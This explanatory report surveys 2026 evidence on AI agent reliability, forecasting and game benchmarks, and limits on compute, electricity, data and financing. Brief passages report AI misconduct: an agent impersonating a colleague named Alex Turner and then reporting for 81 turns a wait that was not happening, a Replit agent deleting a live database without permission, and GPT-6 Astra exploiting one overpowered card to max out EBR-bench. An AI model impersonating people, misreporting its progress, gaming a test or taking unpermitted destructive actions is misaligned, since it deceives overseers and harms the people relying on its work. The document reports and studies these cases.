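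AI agents can still fail badly on long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and record where each run went wrong. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and errors usually had no visible effect until much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

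These figures show that failing agents often had the information they needed. They also show the limits of a common remedy, saving an agent's state and returning to it when something goes wrong. Going back would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent had a faulty plan or policy and would have followed it again. The figures don't measure how often agents recover, because a run in which an agent repaired an early mistake would probably have succeeded and so would not be in the sample.

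The agents did not cause all of the failures. In 26 of one system's 58 runs, a content filter shut down the coordinating model, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Agents recover from mistakes best when they get outside information. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without such information, and Li and colleagues note that asking a model to reconsider can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A programming agent can run its code and read the error message, but an agent writing a business plan has no comparable check. The gap in reliability between checkable tasks and those that require judgement should therefore widen as tasks get longer.

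Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart outside checks can be. Suppose each unit of work, such as one round of editing and testing, is correct with probability p, and each stretch between checks must be free of error with probability at least τ. The longest allowable stretch is then ln(τ) / ln(p) units, which is 13 units when p is 95% and τ is 50%. Without checks, 100 such units would all be correct only 0.6% of the time. With a check every 13 units that repairs 99% of the faulty stretches, the work would be correct after every check at least 96% of the time. This illustrative calculation shows how a process can be reliable even when its components are not, and why the quality of the checks matters so much.

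### Inconsistency over long reasoning

A system can also be unreliable in the sense that it gives different answers to the same question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. For numerical answers, the average squared error is:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. The paper's measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

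The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. When they grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, incoherence rose significantly with length. Harder questions might produce both longer reasoning and more scattered answers, but length also predicted incoherence when the task and the amount of reasoning allowed stayed the same. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model whose reasoning is already incoherent may write more as a result.

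This finding seems to conflict with METR's data, in which Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail. Both can be true, because an agent can fail a task every time but go wrong in a different place on each attempt. Pass-or-fail scoring would record those failures as perfectly consistent.

Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. If a model's mistakes are scattered, a user can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This doesn't help with a systematic mistake, which would itself be the most common answer. It also helps little when an agent acts on the world, since a file deleted in one attempt is gone for the others.

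### What a 50% success rate is worth

An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if its failures are harmless and easy to detect. If attempts were independent and a perfect check existed, five tries would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Real agents gain less from retrying. METR reports that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, so rerunning it indefinitely would solve only about two-thirds of them.

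An agent with an even chance of success on each task will get five in a row right only about 3% of the time, so it is nearly useless for work in which every part must be right and nobody checks. Some failures also can't be undone, and when an agent has the access to cause them, the consequences of failure matter more than the success rate. Li and colleagues mention an agent made by Replit that deleted a live database without permission, at a time when nobody was supposed to change the code.

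Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an agent's code after every few hours' worth of work and wants each stretch to be correct. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and accepts some risk of failure. Once agents are nearly perfect over a few hours, the first engineer gains little from a better model, but the second still benefits whenever the error rate falls. The first could therefore fairly say that a year brought little progress, while the second could fairly say that it brought a lot.

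How soon agents become dependable depends on whether high-reliability horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects them to follow a similar trend. Ord calculated that if the failure rate is constant and the horizon doubles every seven months, agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about one year after reaching 50%, 90% after about two years, and 99% after about four. If the horizon doubled every four and a half months, they would reach 99% after a little over two years.

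Those waits could be longer for real work. Inside OpenAI, the 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October 2026, while the estimated 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter. Arvind Narayanan's team also found that reliability lagged behind ability. If high-reliability horizons keep growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, then with each generation of models it will take longer to get from an agent's first successes at a kind of work to the point where people can stop checking it.

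## How AI systems perform when outcomes are uncertain or the setting is new

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still get a bad result because it misjudged a risk or didn't know how its surroundings worked. Forecasting tests measure how well AI systems judge risks. Games and simulated businesses measure how they act when they must first find out what works. In 2026 AI systems improved at both forecasting and games, but faster at games.

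### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If p is the forecast, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always costs 0.25. If the true chance is q, the average cost of forecasting p is:

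(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The second part comes from chance, and skill can't reduce it. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of 0.30.

Because of luck, it takes many questions to detect a small difference in skill. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives 70% to a series of such events and another gives 80%. The first scores better by an average of only 0.01 per question. That lead takes about 340 independent questions to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

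Test questions must also resolve after the model's training data ends, or the model may simply remember the answers. Even then, a model that can search the web may find them, because an article with an old date may include later updates. If leaks reveal the answers to one question in five, a system whose true average score is 0.10 will appear to score 0.08 (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, mentions several papers that claimed AI had beaten superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Those papers used questions that had already resolved, and many of them report problems with leaked information.

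### Calibration and the reward for guessing

A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest can be just as well calibrated, but scores 0.09 and is much more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

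Most AI benchmarks don't reward calibration. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing can only raise a model's score. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 400. The second guesses and gets a fifth of them right, so it ranks higher with 680 points despite giving 320 wrong answers. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the second model would score 360 and the first would still score 600. With a penalty of x points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above x/(1 + x), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

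Reinforcement learning can encourage AI systems to guess when they are uncertain. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, a lucky guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does. Developers can correct for this by rewarding honest statements of confidence, for instance with the Brier score.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The main public comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. A program writes the other questions, called dataset questions, from templates, using data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Epoch AI notes that the models' training data can't contain the answers, because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts.

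Claims that AI had caught up with expert forecasters on this benchmark go back at least to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), but they were disputed. In March 2026, FRI began reporting results on a "Brier Index", where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* later put superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system at 75.8.

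By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

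"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, so it is more plausible that the superforecasters have a real lead over them that the test was too small to confirm.

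AI systems therefore reached parity on ForecastBench a few months before the late-2026 date once projected, but they were compared with human forecasts from 2024. FRI extrapolates statistically to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a snapshot of past human performance isn't equivalent to people forecasting live. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. FRI planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Superforecasters had not expected to stay ahead for long. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster on an FRI panel in February expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

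Forecasters see the current market price when they answer market questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of them improved on it. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none, human or AI, beat it after a correction for the number of tests. (At the usual 5% threshold, 527 tests would produce about 26 false winners.) Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Copying the price would have scored about as well as either, so their similar scores on these questions are weak evidence that AI has matched human judgement. However, prices combine the views of many people, so failing to beat them does not make someone a poor forecaster.

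Some early comparisons between AI and human forecasters were unfair to AI. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the study compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is typically more accurate than any one of its members. Cassi AI's system combines several models, so comparing it with the superforecasters' median is closer to comparing one group with another.

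### Professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same new questions. This avoids the problem of an old human baseline. *AI forecasting in 2026* collects the results of four of them, with the bots' score given relative to the professionals':

| Quarter | Bots relative to professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
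| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The bots showed no sign of catching up over that year. They may even have fallen further behind, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. The professionals also won the next tournament, held from 7 January to 15 April 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Eleven bots in that tournament used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching for information, and their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences.

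These results don't contradict FRI's, because the tournament ended before FRI announced parity in July and the two sites test different systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that Metaculus's graph of AI progress covers only general models such as GPT and Claude, without specialised forecasting software. On that graph, the best models of May 2026 were close to the combined forecast of ordinary Metaculus users but far from the professionals. The best specialised systems have probably matched the superforecasters of 2024 on ForecastBench, but nobody has shown that AI can match top professionals who answer the same questions at the same time.

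### Running a business

Running a shop involves more than forecasting, because the owner has to order stock before knowing what will sell and then deal with the consequences. Vending-Bench tests this by having an AI agent run a simulated vending business, processing more than 20 million tokens along the way. Although each decision is simple, Wang and colleagues note that every model in the original study had runs that went off course because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck repeating itself.

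Those models date from early 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks, so the failures are poor evidence about current systems. The failures also had little to do with judging demand or risk. For example, an agent that forgets what it has ordered can lose money even if its forecasts are perfect.

More recent experiments have tested AI in real businesses. In July 2026 Wiblin described a café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and concluded that AI still struggled to run a business. He called such projects odd, but the best attempts so far to measure how much worse AI does at messy work than at tidy work. We can't tell from a single shop whether poor results come from a bad manager or a bad location, because no human manager is running an identical shop for comparison. Simulations are better for measuring progress because they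 can repeat the same year many times with different random events, but they include only the surprises their designers thought of.

### Learning an obscure board game

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to find out whether AI systems get better with practice. The systems play Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, which is obscure enough that they probably didn't memorise it in training. Before each game, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Dangers in the wilderness cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. A good player therefore deals with threats using few resources before pursuing objectives.

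The test covers the first five days of the game, which take an experienced person two to four hours and contain 21 objectives. A model plays ten times and can take notes. Only the better of its last two games counts, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models did not improve even across 30 games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and about 0.6 for an expert. As a result, they got about eight rounds a day, roughly half as many as the expert. They also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck could double the achievable score. Detailed advice from an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, whereas the expert had reached 20.

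Epoch AI reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts at EBR-bench, a test based on a card game, by exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players skip most of the planning the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that with the ban in place, the leading models perform better on average than the median human and occasionally match the best human.

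The human figures come from a small sample of 13 people, all acquaintances of the benchmark's creators, and some had played the game before. They finished the study in July and August, before the card was banned. The best of them scored 21 out of 21 and used that card, so recent models have played under a restriction that the people did not face.

Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two, because a model with a high score may have played well from the start. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over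 ten games.

Epoch AI measured human learning as the gain from the first two games to the last two. The players knew their early games didn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. If so, the gap between human and model learning is smaller than it appears.

The models learned only through notes and summaries, with no change to their weights. That counts against Sutton's view that a system with frozen weights can't master a new setting, at least when the setting is one board game. It responds less well to Patel's complaint about his podcast, because that work has no score. An outside audit in July also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Such notes could seriously hinder an agent over months in a job.

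Models have also improved at a better-known card game, the video game Slay the Spire, in which the player climbs a tower and fights with randomly drawn cards. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that the best models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Epoch AI adds that six months earlier models had struggled to win at all.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the discovery of rules

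Chollet designed his ARC-AGI benchmarks to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in a 2025 contest on the second version scored 24%. The best models now score 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what each action does, work out the goal, and then reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. AI systems at first solved almost none. ARC Prize examined 160 of their attempts for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that models sometimes abandoned a correct idea or became fixed on a wrong one.

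The scores then rose within months, as ARC Prize records on its leaderboard:

| Model | Leaderboard date (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | before July | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100% |

Part of the jump in September came from a change in the test software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The earlier models in the table probably ran with the standard software, so 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with Opus 5's 30%. But human players also remember their reasoning between moves, so 99.9% may be a reasonable figure to compare with human scores.

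Developers can also raise a score by trying many settings and publishing the best result. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post gave the highest score across all levels of reasoning effort, and quoted two Stanford researchers' concerns about the practice. ARC Prize published the scores at every level. The level mattered much more with the standard software, where Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than with the other software, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

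With its reasoning preserved, Astra also took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, assuming that an AI might eventually solve a game but would need far more trial and error. People are still much cheaper, since Astra's best run cost about $19,000, enough to pay human testers for more than a thousand games.

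While playing, Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the order of its planned moves, in a shorthand it invented for each game. These notes are hard to reconcile with Javed's claim that no AI system plans with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself. They also weaken the case for Sutton's prediction that AI will do badly wherever nobody supplies the rules.

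The ability is far from universal. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on the second set of grid puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The games are also simple, since an action always has the same effect and each level has a definite end. Players have to deal with missing information but not with random outcomes, whereas investors and doctors have to deal with both. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that a perfect score would not prove human-level AI.

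### The pace compared with checkable tasks

On METR's software tasks, time horizons have doubled roughly every four to five and a half months since 2023. No comparable rate exists for forecasting or games, because nobody has measured performance in either on a scale with no upper limit.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 seem to have risen faster than anything in software, but the rise probably exaggerates the gain in general ability. Scores went from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. On an S-shaped curve with a steepness of 1, that is a gain of three units of ability, which would take more than five years at the average rate that Ho and colleagues measured. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A modest improvement in understanding can therefore turn many failures into successes at once, which may explain the rapid rise.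 Developers may also have trained their models on similar games.

Wiblin reports that METR and others regard the amount of feedback a task provides as the best single predictor of how quickly AI will improve at it. The results here fit that view. A game gives feedback after every move, and a developer can run it a million times, whereas a forecast can be checked only once. The results on Slay the Spire suggest that uncertainty alone doesn't slow AI's improvement much if it can practice many times.

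The results on forecasting and these games include too few data points to establish a trend. EBR-bench is five months old, and its rules changed partway through that period. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply once, and the best models now have no room left to improve on it. Professionals finished ahead of AI systems in all five Metaculus tournaments, and ForecastBench's human baseline is two years old. The evidence from real shops and cafés run by AI is still anecdotal.

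Forecasting scores will also flatten at some point even if AI keeps improving, because no forecaster can remove the part of the Brier score that comes from chance. The best AI systems could pass superforecasters by a wide margin only if superforecasters aren't already close to that limit. FRI considers it possible that AI will exceed superforecasters' accuracy.

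## Whether computing power, data and money can keep growing

Much of AI developers' progress has come from using several times more computing power each year. That growth requires chips, electricity, training data and money, and Todd and Patel both expect it to slow around 2030. The effect of a slowdown would depend on how much performance improves with added computing power, a relationship researchers understand best for pretraining.

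### What ten times the computing power buys

In pretraining, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Some loss will always remain, because nobody can predict exactly how a stranger will finish a sentence. The rest falls as a power of the computing power that goes into training, a relationship known as a scaling law:

L = L_min + A × C^(−α)

Here C is computing power, L_min is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A is a constant. The exponent α sets how fast the removable part of the loss falls as computing power grows. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the removable part by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

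The computing power needed to reduce the removable loss depends heavily on the exponent. Fogelson and colleagues calculated that halving it requires 90 times as much computing power, which implies an exponent of about 0.154.

| Computing power | Removable loss left if α = 0.05 | Removable loss left if α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 70% |
| 100 | 79% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 35% |
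| 1,000,000 | 50% | 12% |

Both columns show diminishing returns. With the lower exponent, the first tenfold increase adds nine units of computing power and removes 11 percentage points of loss. The second adds 90 units and removes just under 10 points, so each unit removes about one-eleventh as much loss as before.

Performance on tasks can still rise steadily while the loss falls by smaller and smaller amounts, as a simple model from Fogelson and colleagues shows. If an answer needs T correct tokens in a row and the removable loss per token is L, the chance of a fully correct answer is about e^(−LT). Suppose T is 100, L starts at 0.05 and α is 0.154, so that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts L by about 30%. Over six such increases, the success rate goes from 0.7% to 3%, 9%, 18%, 30%, 43% and 55%. After the first two, each increase adds 9 to 13 percentage points.

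These gains will continue only while computing power keeps growing exponentially. Fogelson and colleagues note that scores on Ho and colleagues' ability scale rise roughly with the logarithm of computing power. If computing power's growth slowed from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, it would contribute about a quarter as much to progress on that scale.

### Training runs and chips

In 2024, Epoch AI examined four possible limits on the growth of training runs: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and delays in passing results between chips. It concluded that training runs could probably keep growing about fourfold a year to 2030, which would allow runs of 2 × 10^29 operations. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion in September 2025 and identified a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. Google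 DeepMind commissioned that study, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, but the conclusions are Epoch AI's own.

Growth has so far kept up with the 2024 projection. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Together, these two trends imply that computing power grows 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The estimate is less certain for recent models because companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025.

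Training runs may soon stop getting longer, which would remove one source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that developers have made runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods and may finish ahead. On current trends, the leading runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

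Chip production is growing more slowly than training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they could be due to chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are still expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the chips Broadcom makes with Google and ships each quarter doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

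The leading developers have grown faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would be using all of it in less than three and a half years.

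After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it every year, the industry would have to spend about 2.7 times as much each year, even with chips improving by 49% a year. Starting from a trillion dollars in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of present world output. Epoch AI's article concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. This view is more cautious than that of *AI in 2030*, and puts the likely slowdown in frontier computing around the end of the decade or slightly earlier.

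AI companies also need computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% during the year. High demand brings in revenue to pay for more chips, but in the meantime, chips used to serve customers can't be used for training.

### Electricity

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's consumption, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects it to reach the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year over the previous two years.

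Since mid-2024, the record for electrical capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that each watt supports about 40% more computing every year. More efficient chips therefore reduce developers' need for new electricity, but they don't come close to eliminating that need.

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger one by then, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled only about every 11 months. But developers can spread a training run across several sites, so a run can use more computing power than the largest site has.

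Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, so most of the very large ones that will operate in 2028 must already be under construction or close to it. This makes computing capacity easier to predict over the next two years than after that.

### Human-written text and its substitutes

Larger training runs usually need more text as well as more chips. Under a common rule for using computing power efficiently, the amount of text grows with the square root of computing power. If computing power grows fivefold each year, the amount of text needed grows about 2.2-fold each year. A 10,000-fold increase in computing power requires 100 times as much text. The supply of human writing grows far more slowly than that.

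Developers can train on the same text more than once, add images and video, or have existing models write new material. Beren Millidge credited artificially generated reasoning with much of the success of recent models. The main difficulty with model-written material is that a model trained on it can also learn its mistakes. Automatic checks can remove most of those mistakes on tasks where answers can be verified, so a shortage of human text would probably slow progress most on tasks that require judgement.

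*AI in 2030* counts data among the inputs that can keep growing until 2030, and does not list a data shortage among the most credible causes of a slowdown. But that conclusion depends on substitutes for new text working well. One substitute is reinforcement learning, which lets models learn through practice but uses computing power much less efficiently than text prediction. A model predicting text gets a correction at every token, while a model practising a task may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single mark for success or failure. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as text prediction.

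### Investment and borrowing

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the new computing capacity. Fitzgerald (2026) puts their combined capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier (*Follow the CAPEX*). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

These companies are using up their spare cash. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four and the software company Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing by only 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was due to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the second half of that year, but Fitzgerald reports that both already had negative free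 cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that their capital spending exceeded their cash from operations. One quarter can be unusual, and a European fine also contributed to Alphabet's shortfall.

Stock markets have responded unevenly to AI spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were also worried about slowing growth in its search business, so AI spending doesn't explain the whole fall. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it reported that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft had cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

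The largest cloud companies are borrowing more as their cash runs short. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. The Bank also reports repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' future earnings while interest rates are rising. The report gives good reasons to think that funding could fall suddenly rather than level off, though it doesn't predict that funding will fail.

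Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is more optimistic. It examines how Anthropic secured chips and data centres using nearly $50 billion borrowed by other companies, for a programme announced when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt Broadcom protects, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't.

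The deal shows that developers can raise far more than their own revenue would support, and that some investors will lend even without a guarantee. It is also an example of circular financing, because Broadcom guarantees loans that pay for its own products. Broadcom would have to cover losses just when demand for its chips was likely to be weak. The deal is therefore strong evidence that money was available in early 2026, but only weak evidence that it would remain so in a downturn.

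Even if spending stopped growing, computing power would continue to increase for years. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If companies had then held spending constant while chips improved by 49% a year, the stock would have doubled in the first year and grown about 1.7-fold in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. Better methods would add to this. Fogelson and colleagues express the combined effect as:

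effective computing power after t years = C₀ × (g_i × g_h × g_a)^t

Here C₀ is the starting amount, and g_i, g_h and g_a are the yearly growth factors from investment, from better hardware, and from better algorithms and data. If investment stopped growing, g_i would fall to 1, but the other two factors would still raise performance. A deep cut in spending would be more serious, because companies might also dismiss researchers and cancel large training runs.

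### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning helped speed up progress after 2024, when developers were spending very little computing power on it. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued in October 2025 that this was largely a one-time gain. His argument uses OpenAI's published results on AIME, a mathematics contest:

1. Letting a model use 100 times more computation while answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%.
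2. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more.
3. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is worth about 1,000 times more computation while answering.
4. To match that step, reinforcement learning would therefore need to grow about a millionfold.

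Such poor returns didn't matter much while reinforcement learning used little computing power. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were already equal for its Grok 4 model by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would end the period when scaling up reinforcement learning could improve models with little added to the total.

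Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide more systematic evidence from experiments totalling over 400,000 hours of chip time. They describe the returns with an S-shaped curve that levels off:

gain = (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and 100 times gives 99%, after which further training on that setup adds almost nothing. The curve therefore supports Ord's view that more of the same training gives poor returns. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning as a whole is close to its limit, because a different training method can have a higher ceiling.

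Ord's estimate relies on narrower evidence, mainly one kind of mathematics test and charts from which OpenAI had removed the computing figures. He did find a similar pattern when he compared later OpenAI models on programming and science questions. However, his calculation assumes that developers will keep using roughly the same methods, and they have strong reasons to look for better ones.

For similar reasons, the February 2026 commentary on METR's revised test forecast that the doubling time of time horizons would lengthen during 2026, rising from about three and a half months to seven months in 2027.

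The slowdown was not apparent by November. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. If progress had returned to the slower rate for the past year, the best models would now score about eight points below the trend. A small recent slowdown might not be visible in a straight line fitted to two years of data, but one of that size probably would be.

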